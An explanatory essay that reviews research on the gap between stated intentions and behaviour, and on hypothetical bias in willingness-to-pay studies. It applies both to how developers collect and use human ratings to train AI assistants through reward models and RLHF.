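# The intention-behaviour gap and human feedback for AI: how well stated willingness predicts what people rate and reward

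## What surveys ask and what AI training needs

The intention-behaviour gap is the difference between what people say they will do and what they later do. Psychologists study it in areas such as exercise, medication and therapy appointments, and economists face a similar problem with surveys about products and prices. The gap also matters for AI because companies train and evaluate AI assistants on people's judgements of the assistants' answers, and these judgements cost far more to collect than questionnaire replies.

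Suppose a developer surveys the users of her AI assistant. Most say they would happily rate its answers, and most say they value accuracy above everything else. She wonders whether she can use the survey instead of collecting ratings, which would be expensive. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the main method for training on such ratings, puts the price of a single human judgement at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, so a hundred thousand comparisons would cost between $100,000 and more than a million.

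Her decision depends on whether people will give feedback at all, what they will rate highly, and whether the survey or the ratings are better to train on when the two disagree.

The users' promise to rate answers concerns only whether feedback will arrive, and the developer can check it by adding a rating button and counting who presses it. Their vote for accuracy concerns what they will rate highly. To check that, she would have to show people several answers to the same question and see whether they rate the more accurate ones higher. Neither check can settle what to train on, because that is partly a question of values. If users ask for accuracy but give higher ratings to charming answers, she still has to choose between what they said in the survey and how they rated the answers.

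Low participation can also distort the ratings a developer collects. People who rate answers may differ from people who don't, and the answers that get rated may differ from the rest. Researchers call this selection bias. If the people most willing to rate like long answers more than other users do, the data will overstate how much users in general like them, even if every rating is honest.

### Intentions and preferences

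An intention is a person's own statement that they will perform a particular action. Researchers usually measure it on a survey scale, such as by asking how strongly someone agrees with "I intend to rate five answers this week". Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, describe such intentions as instructions that people give themselves. They distinguish the level (how many answers) from the commitment (how determined the person is to rate them). A yes to "Would you rate answers?" specifies neither, so it gives the developer a weak measure of intention. This problem is separate from the gap between intention and behaviour, which hundreds of studies have measured.

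A stated preference is what a person says they want or value when asked in general terms or about a hypothetical case. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019), in *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*, sum up the method of collecting these preferences as "just asking". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, use a typical example from PRISM, a public dataset that links survey answers to ratings of AI responses. In the survey, people marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that an AI model gives factual and informative responses.

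An instruction can be a stated preference too. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent (a system that acts on the user's behalf) to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may well book an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but never thought to mention.

A revealed preference is what a person's choices, or their ratings of concrete options, imply that they want. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice, without reference to mental states. Economists largely did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), which treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which someone holds one thing to be better than another. On that reading, choices and survey answers are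 both evidence about a preference, and either can mislead. A choice can mislead, for example, when a traveller clicks on a flight with a long layover by mistake.

There are ordinary reasons to expect stated and revealed preferences to differ. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the distinction to language models themselves, links stated preferences to ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, and revealed ones to behaviour constrained by context and trade-offs. For example, a survey respondent can rate accuracy, clarity, safety and brevity as very important without having to choose among them. A person comparing two actual answers may have to give up a little precision for an explanation they can follow.

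Market researchers faced this problem decades ago. According to Ben-Akiva and colleagues, early studies asked people to rank a product's attributes by importance. The rankings helped firms group buyers and target advertising, but they did not reliably predict demand. In 1983 researchers began showing people menus of concrete products and asking which one they would pick. A menu of paper towels, for example, might list price, number of sheets, absorbency, strength when wet and brand. The developer's question about accuracy resembles the ranking task, while a comparison of two AI answers resembles choosing from a menu.

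Economists still class choices from the paper-towel menus as stated preferences, because respondents don't receive the towels they choose. Chen and colleagues class ratings of AI responses as revealed preferences, although raters usually have nothing at stake either. Hypothetical bias, the difference between answers given when nothing is at stake and choices with real consequences, can therefore affect ratings as well as surveys.

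### How ratings become training

Preference data are ratings, rankings or reactions to AI responses that developers use to train or evaluate a model. The classic way to train on them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use them to fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. Finally, the language model produces many responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

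Human feedback for AI training usually takes the form of comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks a preference, perhaps on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Developers often keep only which answer won. They can also build comparisons from answers that were scored separately, for example by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Either way, the rater only has to recognise the better answer, which is far easier than writing a good one.

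To turn wins and losses into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each response a number r, the reward, and connects the numbers to choices by this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

If response A has a reward of 3 and response B has a reward of 2, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. A high reward therefore means that a response is likely to be picked over its rivals, but not necessarily that it is good.

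Training adjusts the reward model's scores to reduce the total penalty across all pairs. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. If the model predicted a 73% chance that the rater would choose A, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the formula does not imply that human values really are a single number.

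The developer's survey could help to choose a criterion, but it doesn't provide data for training a reward model of this kind. Such a model needs a prompt, two responses and a verdict, and "accuracy matters most" contains none of them. A person or another AI model still has to compare pairs of responses and decide which is more accurate. An AI model can do this by applying written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, and Lambert puts the cost of an AI judgement at less than a cent. The responses should also come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write.

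Some methods skip the reward model and tune the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *PRISM-X*. RLHF is also now one part of a longer training process. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check automatically whether an answer is right, so human judgements matter most where no such check exists.

Those judgements are not ground truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters work under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable raters may disagree, and that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Sometimes every answer on offer is wrong, and the winner is only the least wrong. If the losing answers are all obviously bad, the reward model may learn crude lessons about format and refusals and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

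### When a rating is itself only a statement

A rating is closer to behaviour than a survey answer is, because the person has read and scored a particular response. But it is still a statement when compared with later use of the product, since someone can give a response full marks and never open the app again.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, lists several signals a developer might look at in a live chatbot: whether users press thumbs up or thumbs down, whether they continue the conversation, whether their next message sounds pleased or annoyed, and whether they come back the next day. A thumbs-up, a score or a ranking is explicit feedback, a deliberate judgement of a response. Continuing and returning are behavioural signals, things users do without being asked for a judgement. Han and colleagues trained on heart-emoji reactions,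 which they described as practical stand-ins for satisfaction.

Coming back the next day is not conclusive evidence either, since people return to things out of habit. Kirk and colleagues distinguish what people reward in a short evaluation from how it may affect them over a longer time, and even a month of usage data might not show those longer-term effects.

The measure closest to behaviour is not always the best guide to what a person wants, which complicates the choice of what to train on. A user who sincerely wants accuracy may be unable to check the facts in an answer, and so reward the one that sounds most confident. In that case, her survey reply is the better guide. In the example of the flight to Washington, behaviour may be the better guide, because the traveller's past bookings might have shown a dislike of long layovers that the written instruction left out. Ellis and Huang note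 the general trade-off. A statement can in principle be as precise as its author likes, whereas a few choices can fit many different preferences, but people may struggle to write the precise statement.

### Reading the numbers

Studies that compare what people say with what they do often report a correlation, r, which measures how closely two quantities move together. It runs from -1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect one). If r = 0.5 between intention and behaviour, the best guess for a person whose intention is one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average is behaviour half a standard deviation above average. If both quantities also follow a bell curve, two in three people with above-average intentions show above-average behaviour, compared with one in two by chance.

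Squaring the correlation r gives the share of variance explained. Variance measures how much people differ, using squared distances from the average. If r is 0.5, a quarter of the variance in behaviour is associated with differences in intention. "Explained" is a statistical term here and doesn't mean that intentions cause the behaviour.

A correlation also doesn't show how far the total number of ratings falls short of what users promised. If every user rates exactly a tenth as many answers as they promised, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though 90% of the promised ratings are missing.

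Experiments more often report a standardised difference, d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose users who saw a reminder rate six answers a week on average, other users rate five, and the standard deviation is two. Then d is 0.5, and with bell-shaped data the average reminded user rates more answers than about 69% of the others. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

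Sheeran and Webb stress that correlational and experimental evidence are not interchangeable. A strong correlation shows that intentions help to predict who will act, but it takes an experiment to find out how much behaviour would change if someone raised people's intentions. For example, opinionated people may both promise more ratings and give more of them. If so, a banner that persuades everyone else to promise ratings might produce few extra ratings.

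Predictions also differ in whether they are about individual people or items. An individual-level prediction is about what one person will do, such as whether a user will leave a rating or which of two answers she will prefer. An item-level prediction is about which answers a group will favour. It can succeed where an individual-level prediction fails, because personal quirks partly cancel in an average. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's general appeal and a personal quirk, and the quirks have nine times the variance of the appeal. If the quirks are independent, one person's scores correlate with general appeal at only about 0.32, while the average scores of a hundred people correlate with it at about 0.96.

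A standard reward model uses such pooled judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that pooling many raters' comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". It produces a single score that depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and fitted the model. The reward difference of 1 in the worked example fits a crowd in which everyone mildly prefers A and picks it 73% of the time equally as well as one in which 73% always pick A and the other 27% never do. A developer who ships one assistant to everybody might accept that ambiguity, but one who wants to tailor the assistant to each user needs to resolve it.

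## How well intentions predict behaviour across hundreds of studies

The best-known summary of research comparing intentions with later behaviour is Paschal Sheeran's 2002 review, which pooled ten earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies and 82,107 participants. Researchers had measured what people intended to do and later what they did. Sheeran and Webb give the average correlation between the two as 0.53. Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, express the same result as intentions accounting for 28% of the variance in behaviour.

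Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of 0.5 large. According to Sheeran and Webb, intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes, social norms, self-confidence or personality do. Other reviews put the correlation somewhat lower. *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) reports an average of 0.47 across 48 tests, and *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) cites reviews in which intentions explained between 18% and 23% of the variance in behaviour.

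Even a correlation of 0.53 leaves a lot of uncertainty about what any one person will do. Suppose the number of answers users rate each week is normally distributed, with a mean of five and a standard deviation of two. Without a survey, the developer can expect about two-thirds of users to rate between three and seven answers. If she surveys them and picks out those whose intention is one standard deviation above average, her best guess for this group is about six answers, and two-thirds of them will rate between roughly 4.4 and 7.8. The survey raises her guess by about one answer but only narrows the range from 4 answers wide to about 3.4. About 27% of this group will rate fewer answers than the average user does.

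The correlation also compares different people, so it doesn't show whether one user rates more in the weeks when she means to. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, think researchers often overlook this. They cite a study in which about half the variance in exercise intentions, and over three-quarters of the variance in daily activity, came from day-to-day changes within the same people. Someone may run out of habit on a day when she hadn't planned to, and on another day skip a run she had intended. A group of such people could still show a fairly strong correlation, because those who generally intend to run more also generally run more.

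### What happens when intentions rise

Past behaviour could produce a correlation between intentions and later behaviour even if intentions had no effect. *Does Intention Strength Moderate the Intention–Health Behavior Relationship for Covid-19 Protection Behaviors?* (Conner, Wilding and Norman, 2023) surveyed 503 British adults about eight precautions, such as wearing a mask and opening windows, and surveyed them again two months later. Later behaviour correlated at 0.45 with intention and at 0.60 with past behaviour.

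Past behaviour also correlated with intention at 0.45. Given those three figures, a standard adjustment for past behaviour reduces the correlation between intention and later behaviour to about 0.25. Much of the original 0.45 therefore seems to come from people who were already taking a precaution, said they would carry on, and did. But the adjustment may remove too much, since earlier intentions may have led people to start taking the precaution.

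Experiments can control for past behaviour by randomly assigning people either to a treatment that strengthens their intentions or to a control group, so that past behaviour should be about the same in both groups. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 such experiments. On average, the treatments raised intentions by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36. If the data are normally distributed, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but exceeded only about 64% of them in behaviour.

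Prestwich and colleagues conclude that people's intentions control their behaviour less than the correlations had suggested, but the experimental results are close to what those correlations predict. If the whole correlation of 0.53 were causal, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations, as the experiments did, should raise behaviour by 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35, almost exactly what they found. Behaviour changed modestly in large part because intentions did too. This match doesn't prove that intentions caused all of the change, since a treatment might also teach a skill or build confidence.

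The match is worse for exercise. *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention* (Rebar, Rhodes and Gardner, 2019) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which intentions rose by d = 0.45 but activity rose by only 0.15. The paper takes 0.49 as the typical correlation between intention and physical activity. If that correlation were entirely causal, activity would have been expected to rise by 0.22.

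### Who makes up the gap

In 1998 Orbell and Sheeran proposed sorting people into four groups by whether they intended to act and whether they then did. Psychologists call people who intend to act but don't "inclined abstainers". When Sheeran reviewed studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, the median share of people who intended to act but didn't was 47% of those who intended to. Only 7% of people who did not intend to act acted anyway.

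Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013), in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, pooled ten studies with 3,899 participants to get the table's percentages for physical activity at the level that public health guidelines recommend. The percentages are shares of the whole sample and add up to 101 because of rounding.

| | Was active enough | Was not |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to be | 42% | 36% |
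| Did not intend to be | 2% | 21% |

Rhodes and de Bruijn define the gap as the share of people who intended to act but did not follow through. They report 46% in their results, which is consistent with the table, but 48% in their statement of what the study adds.

Nearly everyone whose behaviour didn't match their intention had meant to be active and wasn't. This is partly because about 78% of the sample meant to be active. But intenders were also much less likely to do as they said, with 46% going against their stated intention, compared with about 9% of non-intenders.

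Two studies can report the same correlation between intentions and behaviour but very different shares of people who intend to act and don't. Rebar and colleagues showed this by simulating data with a correlation of 0.49. When both intentions and activity followed a bell curve, 16% of the simulated people had high intentions and low activity, and 22% had low intentions and high activity. When the data were skewed as in real exercise studies, those shares were 30% and 4%.

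The two-by-two table doesn't distinguish lukewarm intenders from determined ones. *Why Do Even Strong Intenders Sometimes Fail to Act?* (Conner and Norman, 2024) describes a study of physical activity that measured intention on a seven-point scale. Among people who scored 5, just above the midpoint, 28% did the recommended amount, compared with 33% of those who scored 6 and 51% of those who scored 7. Strength of intention clearly mattered, but about half of those with the highest score still fell short.

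How well intentions predict behaviour also depends on how researchers define success. Conner and Norman also asked 392 student members of a university sports centre how strongly they agreed that they would exercise there at least three times a week over the next few months, then used swipe cards to record their visits for two weeks. The 127 students who gave the highest possible answer averaged 2.9 visits a week, very close to what they had said, although individuals varied a great deal. The whole group averaged 1.4. If success had required three visits a week, a student who went twice would have been counted as a failure, the same as one who never went.

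### How often people report their own behaviour

In the largest recent review of exercise, *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, Yang, Li and Liu (2025) pooled 92 studies with 47,548 participants. They found an average correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour, lower than Sheeran's, which means intention explained about 17% of the variance in behaviour. Correlations in individual samples ranged from -0.04 to 0.77, far more variation than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to what a study of a new group will find. The average was 0.53 among university students and 0.31 among people over 60.

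Yang and colleagues warn that most research in the field relies on people's own reports of how much they exercise, and that many studies measure intention and exercise at the same time. Armitage and Conner excluded studies that measured intention and behaviour at the same time, because behaviour reported alongside an intention is past behaviour. Its correlation with intention can't show how well intentions predict later behaviour.

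Self-reports can make intentions look more predictive than they are, even when behaviour is measured after intention. Someone who told researchers in March that she would exercise may overestimate how much she did in April, or may want to seem consistent. Armitage and Conner found 63 tests that measured behaviour after intention, of which 44 relied on self-reports and only 19 on records or independent observers. Intention and perceived control (how far people feel that the act is up to them) together explained 31% of the variance in self-reported behaviour (a correlation of 0.55) and 20% in observed behaviour (0.44).

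The difference can be larger. For physical activity, Conner and Norman's 2022 review cites figures of 26% for self-reports and 12% for objective measures. Armitage and Conner also describe a study of tax evasion in which people's attitudes and perceived social norms correlated with the evasion they admitted to, but not with the evasion recorded in official documents.

Some of this difference may arise because objective measures and intention questions cover different behaviour, rather than because people remember their own behaviour too favourably. A step counter, for example, records a walk to the bus, which a question about planned exercise sessions doesn't cover. The objective measure may therefore be more accurate but match the question less well.

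### When intentions predict better

Stability over time seems to matter most to how well intentions predict behaviour. Conner and Norman's 2022 review cites seven studies of physical activity in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 when they were stable (36% of the variance) and at only 0.27 when they were not (7%). *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* (Rhodes, Cox and Sayar, 2022) also lists stability among the key factors. In a study of healthy eating, intentions that held steady over six months better predicted what people ate over six years.

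Researchers measure how stable an intention is by asking about it twice. In the Covid-19 study, they asked the second time in the same survey that recorded behaviour. Someone who had stopped wearing a mask by then might have reported a weaker intention because she had stopped. That would make unstable intentions look like worse predictors than they were. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking both times before the behaviour begins.

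Conner and colleagues also measured the strength of each intention by asking people how certain they were of it, how important and morally right the precaution seemed to them, how much they knew about it and how much they had thought about it. Stronger intentions predicted behaviour better. But strength made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for how stable the intention was, whether people put the precaution ahead of other goals, and whether it conflicted with those goals. Strong intentions seem to predict behaviour better mainly because they last and because other goals don't interfere with them.

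People also carry out their intentions more often when the act is easy, according to Sheeran and Webb. Believing that the act is easy has a less consistent effect. Armitage and Conner found 19 suitable studies, nine of which showed that intentions predict behaviour better among people who feel more in control of it. This may be because people are poor judges of how hard something will be.

Sheeran and Webb report that intentions predict behaviour better when they come from a person's own view of the act than from social pressure. Intentions based on feelings about the act also predict behaviour better than those based on thoughts about its likely consequences. People who expect to regret not acting are more likely to act.

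Jekauc and colleagues also recommend that the question about intention and the measure of behaviour share the same target, action, context and time. Researchers often ask whether people intend to exercise regularly over the next six months and then count their minutes of activity in a single week. It would be better to ask "Do you intend to attend the fitness course this Friday?" and record who attends on Friday. The developer could replace "Would you rate answers?" with "Will you press thumbs up or thumbs down on at least one answer in the app this week?", because she can count who does that.

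How well people's answers predict their behaviour may depend on the verb in the question. Armitage and Conner compared questions about what people want to do, what they intend to do and what they predict they will do. Combined with perceived control, wanting explained 22% of the variance in behaviour, intending 33% and predicting 29%. The figure for wanting is uncertain because it comes from only three tests. Still, asking users whether they "would like to" rate answers probably predicts their behaviour less well than asking whether they intend to or expect to.

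### Forgetting and habit

Many people who don't act on an intention have forgotten it. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intention after five seconds, and 24% did when they had to divide their attention. Prestwich and colleagues cite a study of breast self-examination in which 70% of those who had intended to do one, but hadn't, said they had forgotten. In a study of exercise, 45% of those who didn't follow through said they had been too busy. Both reasons are fairly easy to admit to, so the true shares may be lower.

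A specific plan can help people act on their intentions. In an experiment that Prestwich and colleagues describe, participants had to collect a coupon from a nearby room later on. Among the half who planned exactly how they would collect it, 80% did so, compared with 50% of those who planned how they would spend it. Those who planned the collection were also quicker to recognise words connected with the route, such as "corridor", which suggests that planning had made them more alert to the moment to act.

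Experience with an act first strengthens the link between intention and behaviour and later weakens it. Sheeran and Webb attribute the strengthening to experience making intentions more stable. After enough repetition, the act becomes automatic, and people do it whether or not they have formed an intention. Someone who has never rated an AI answer can only guess whether she will. After a few weeks of rating answers she knows, and after a year she may tap the thumbs-up without thinking.

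The evidence for the downward half of that curve is weaker than it looks. In an earlier review, eight of nine studies found that intentions predict behaviour less well among people with strong habits. But very few people exercise a lot without intending to, so the relationship between intention and exercise isn't a straight line. Rebar and colleagues warn that statistical methods that assume a straight line can then produce an effect of habit that isn't real.

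### When the question changes the behaviour

Asking people what they intend to do can change what they do. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. In one experiment, researchers asked some students about their intentions to exercise. Two months later, 26% of them reported exercising, compared with 14% of students who had not answered the question.

Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, pooled 116 published tests and found that asking such questions had an average effect of d = 0.24 on later behaviour. The effect was larger for easy acts, for socially desirable ones and among students. The true average may be smaller, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. Wood and colleagues also tested several explanations, including the idea that people act to avoid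 the discomfort of inconsistency, and found little support for any of them.

Wood and colleagues also cite research in which asking about an act made people with a negative attitude to it less likely to do it. A survey could therefore push willing users towards rating and reluctant users away from it, which would make the survey look like a better predictor than it is for users who never see it.

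### Why a rare act caps the correlation

Most of these studies concern things that a large share of people do. Rating AI answers might be much rarer, and rarity alone can make a correlation small. Suppose the developer surveys 1,000 users, and 500 say they will rate answers. Over the next month ten people do, all from the 500 who said yes.

| | Rated | Did not rate |
|---|---|---|
| Said yes | 10 | 490 |
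| Said no | 0 | 500 |

For a two-by-two table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the correlation is:

r = (ad - bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here that gives a correlation of 5,000 / 49,749, or about 0.10. The answers explain 1% of the variance, even though nobody who said no went on to rate. A correlation of 0.10 is the highest these totals allow, because every rater had said yes.

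The highest possible correlation depends on the mismatch between how many people say yes and how many act. If 100 of the same 500 people who said yes had become raters, it would be 0.33. If only 20 people had said yes and the ten raters were among them, it would be 0.70, so a more demanding question might raise the maximum a great deal. A finer scale would help less, because even if intentions followed a bell curve and the ten raters had the ten highest scores, the correlation would be only about 0.27.

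The correlation between intention and behaviour also has a ceiling for exercise, though a higher one. The percentages from Rhodes and de Bruijn correspond to a correlation of about 0.38. Given how many people intended to exercise and how many did, it could not have exceeded about 0.48.

Despite the correlation of only 0.10, the survey would help a developer decide whom to invite to a feedback programme. She could leave out everyone who said no, which would halve the number of invitations without losing any raters. Ignoring the survey would therefore be a mistake, but it would be a worse one to read that intentions correlate with behaviour at 0.53 and plan for 500 raters, since 98% of the people who said yes never rated anything.

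### From health behaviour to a rating button

Pressing a button to rate an answer is far easier than going to the gym, and because the button is right next to the answer, users don't have to remember their intention for weeks. Both differences should help them do what they said. But most people care about their health and have thought about exercise before a researcher asks, while few users will have given any thought to rating AI answers. An intention formed on the spot in a survey may not last until the user next opens the app. None of these studies measured how stable such intentions are.

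The correlation of 0.53 and the finding that about half of people who intend to act follow through are therefore the results least likely to carry over to AI feedback. Both come largely from acts that people perform often or have strong reasons to perform. If half of users say they will rate and only one in a hundred does, neither figure is arithmetically possible.

The finding that a "no" is reliable is more likely to carry over, since few people go out of their way to do something they had no intention of doing. It could fail if the app interrupts users with a pop-up and some of them press a button just to get rid of it. The advice about matching the question to the act should carry over too, because it isn't specific to health. Past behaviour should also remain a good predictor, and the developer may already have a log of who rated answers last month. Since she will be counting clicks,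 the results for observed behaviour are a fairer comparison than those for self-reports.

Forgetting to rate an answer is probably different from forgetting a medical check for a month. A user who has just received an answer is usually busy using it, which is more like the divided attention in the five-second experiment. A well-timed prompt might help, but it could also change which users and answers end up in the data.

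Saying yes in a company's survey also takes no effort, and people may do so out of politeness, much as hypothetical bias can inflate what they say they would pay for a product. Rating mostly benefits someone else, whereas exercise benefits the person who does it. In that respect, a request to donate data to researchers is a closer comparison than exercise.

The question-behaviour effect might be fairly large because rating is so easy, or negligible if users don't see rating as something they ought to do. The developer can measure it by sending her question to a random half of her users and comparing how many clicks each half makes. Any difference is the effect of the survey, provided she counts everyone she sent it to, including those who ignored it. She can also see how many of the people who said yes went on to rate an answer.

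## Stated willingness to pay compared with real payment

Economists can measure in money how far people fall short of what they said they would pay, which a correlation can't show. They ask one group what they would pay for a mug, have another group actually pay for it, and divide the first average by the second. If people say $12 and pay $8, the ratio is 1.5, so they overstated by 50%. A ratio of 1 means there is no hypothetical bias.

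The economist Peter Bohm published an influential comparison of stated and real willingness to pay in 1972. Crane (2018) recounts in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* that the problem became urgent after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, because lawyers had to work out what it was worth to clean up the oil and protect Alaska's wildlife, and an unpolluted coastline has no market price.

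### How economists ask about price

Researchers can ask an open question about the most a person would pay, or a yes/no question about whether the person would buy at a given price. A yes/no answer shows only whether the person's limit is above or below that price, so researchers show different prices to different people. If 80% say yes to a mug at $5, 50% at $10 and 20% at $15, the median limit is $10.

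In a choice experiment, people choose between bundles of features, as with the menu of paper towels, and price is one of the features. They can also choose to buy nothing. Researchers use the choices to estimate a score, u, for how much each feature adds to a product's appeal. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, give the usual rule for turning these scores into money. A person's limit is the highest price p for which

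u(features) + u(p) ≥ u(buying nothing)

Suppose the mug's features score 3, buying nothing scores 1, and each dollar of price subtracts 0.25. The most a buyer would pay is then $8, because at that price the mug scores 3 - 0.25 × 8 = 1, the same as buying nothing.

The real payments in these comparisons usually come from experiments too, such as a classroom set up as a shop where participants have money to spend. In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues counted 39 studies that compared hypothetical choices with laboratory choices that had real consequences, and only seven that compared them with behaviour in a natural setting. They therefore define hypothetical bias as a deviation, in either direction, from choices made in a more realistic setting. In surveys about travel, for example, people often value saving time less than their actual journeys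 imply.

### How much people overstate

In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three. Later meta-analyses mostly found less overstatement. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) included only studies that used the same method to elicit stated and real amounts. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered far more studies, including unpublished ones. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at private goods and services, the kind that companies sell to individuals. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) covered private goods and public goods such as environmental protection.

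| Meta-analysis | Studies (comparisons) | Stated amount divided by real amount |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 (58) | about 3 on average |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 (83) | 2.60 on average, median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | about 130 (908) | almost 2 on average |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 (115) | 1.21 on average |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 (462) | 2.11 on average, median 1.41 |

*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues, 2025), a more recent meta-analysis, covers choices rather than amounts of money. It pools ten studies that used choice experiments to predict real health decisions. The predictions correctly identified 89% of the people who later accepted what was on offer, but only 52% of those who declined it.

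Those percentages can be misleading when few people accept. If 100 people in 1,000 accept, 89 of them would be predicted to accept, but so would 432 of the 900 who decline. Only 17% of the people predicted to accept would actually do so. As with exercise, a "no" is much more reliable than a "yes".

### Why the estimates differ so much

A few extreme results account for much of the variation. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ten highest ratios average 10.3 and the other 73 average 1.54. Those ten raise the overall average to 2.60. The median describes a typical study better, but Murphy and colleagues found no pattern that a researcher could use to predict whether her study will be one of the extreme ones.

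Schmidt and Bijmolt's estimate is lower partly because they left out two comparisons with ratios of about 8 and 9, and averaged the logarithms of the rest, which gives high ratios less influence. For example, the ordinary average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 2.

The 21% figure may also be too low because of a mistake with the logarithms. The paper says it uses natural logarithms, but the values it prints for the two excluded comparisons, 0.9079 and 0.9582, are base-10 logarithms of their ratios. If the other values are base-10 too, the average overstatement is about 54%.

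The type of good does not consistently predict the size of the bias. List and Gallet found less bias for private goods than for public ones, while Murphy and colleagues got mixed results. Atozou and colleagues cite another review that found more bias for private goods. In their own data, the medians are almost identical, at 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones.

The meta-analyses also seem to disagree about how best to ask. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people made choices, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt found more, but the two teams defined choices differently. Murphy and colleagues included both yes/no questions and choice experiments. Schmidt and Bijmolt grouped yes/no questions with open ones and compared both with choice experiments. Both results could be right if yes/no questions produce little bias and choice experiments produce more, although Penn and Hu found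 that choice experiments reduce bias.

The bias might also depend on price. Murphy and colleagues' model predicts almost no bias when people say they would pay $10, and a stated-to-real ratio of 2 when they say $32.50. Some of this increase is built into the calculation, because exaggeration raises both the stated amount and the ratio. Schmidt and Bijmolt used the real amount instead and found that each extra dollar raised the ratio by only about 0.02%, which was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

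Published ratios of stated to real payment vary too much for a developer to correct her own survey results by dividing them by one. There is also no agreed discount for the hypothetical bids for AI subscriptions that Kirk and colleagues collected in PRISM-X.

### Ways to reduce the bias

The simplest remedy, which economists call cheap talk, is to tell respondents that people often say they would spend more than they really do, and ask them not to do this. According to Crane's account of Penn and Hu's results, cheap talk reduces the gap between stated and real amounts by 41%. If people say they would pay $20 for something they would really pay $10 for, cheap talk would bring the stated amount down to about $16.

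Some individual studies found that cheap talk made no difference. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) suggests that these studies may have had little bias to remove, since cheap talk works better where the bias is larger. It also works better for public goods and when combined with other remedies.

Researchers can also ask people how certain they are, and count only the confident yeses. Crane reports that certainty questions reduce the gap by 99%, which would bring the $20 down to $10.10. But they can do this without accurately identifying who will buy. If respondents rate their certainty from 1 to 10, a researcher can often find a cut-off at which the number of confident yeses equals the number of buyers, even if many of the confident respondents don't buy. A developer who used this method should choose the cut-off on one group of users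 and test it on another.

### Making the answer matter

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that people reveal what they would pay if their answers have consequences, even when the survey takes no money from them. Suppose a town asks residents whether it should build a park and charge each of them $50, and says the council will act on the result. A resident who would rather keep the $50 has a reason to vote no. On this view, survey answers don't generally overstate what people would pay, and the large ratios of stated to real payment come from surveys that gave people no reason to answer carefully.

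Some evidence supports this. Crane reports that stressing the importance of honest answers reduces the gap by 95%. In Atozou and colleagues' data, comparisons that used a remedy had a median ratio of 1.08, against 1.58 for the rest. So a typical well-designed survey may have little bias.

However, the average ratio with a remedy was still 1.42, so some of these surveys overstated real payment by a wide margin. Only 17 of the comparisons included an explicit question about consequences, so the low median mostly reflects other remedies. The remedies may also look more effective than they are because researchers tested them where overstatement was worst. In nine studies that Murphy and colleagues examined, the average ratio fell from 5.42 without a remedy to 1.59 with one, but 5.42 is about twice the average for their whole dataset.

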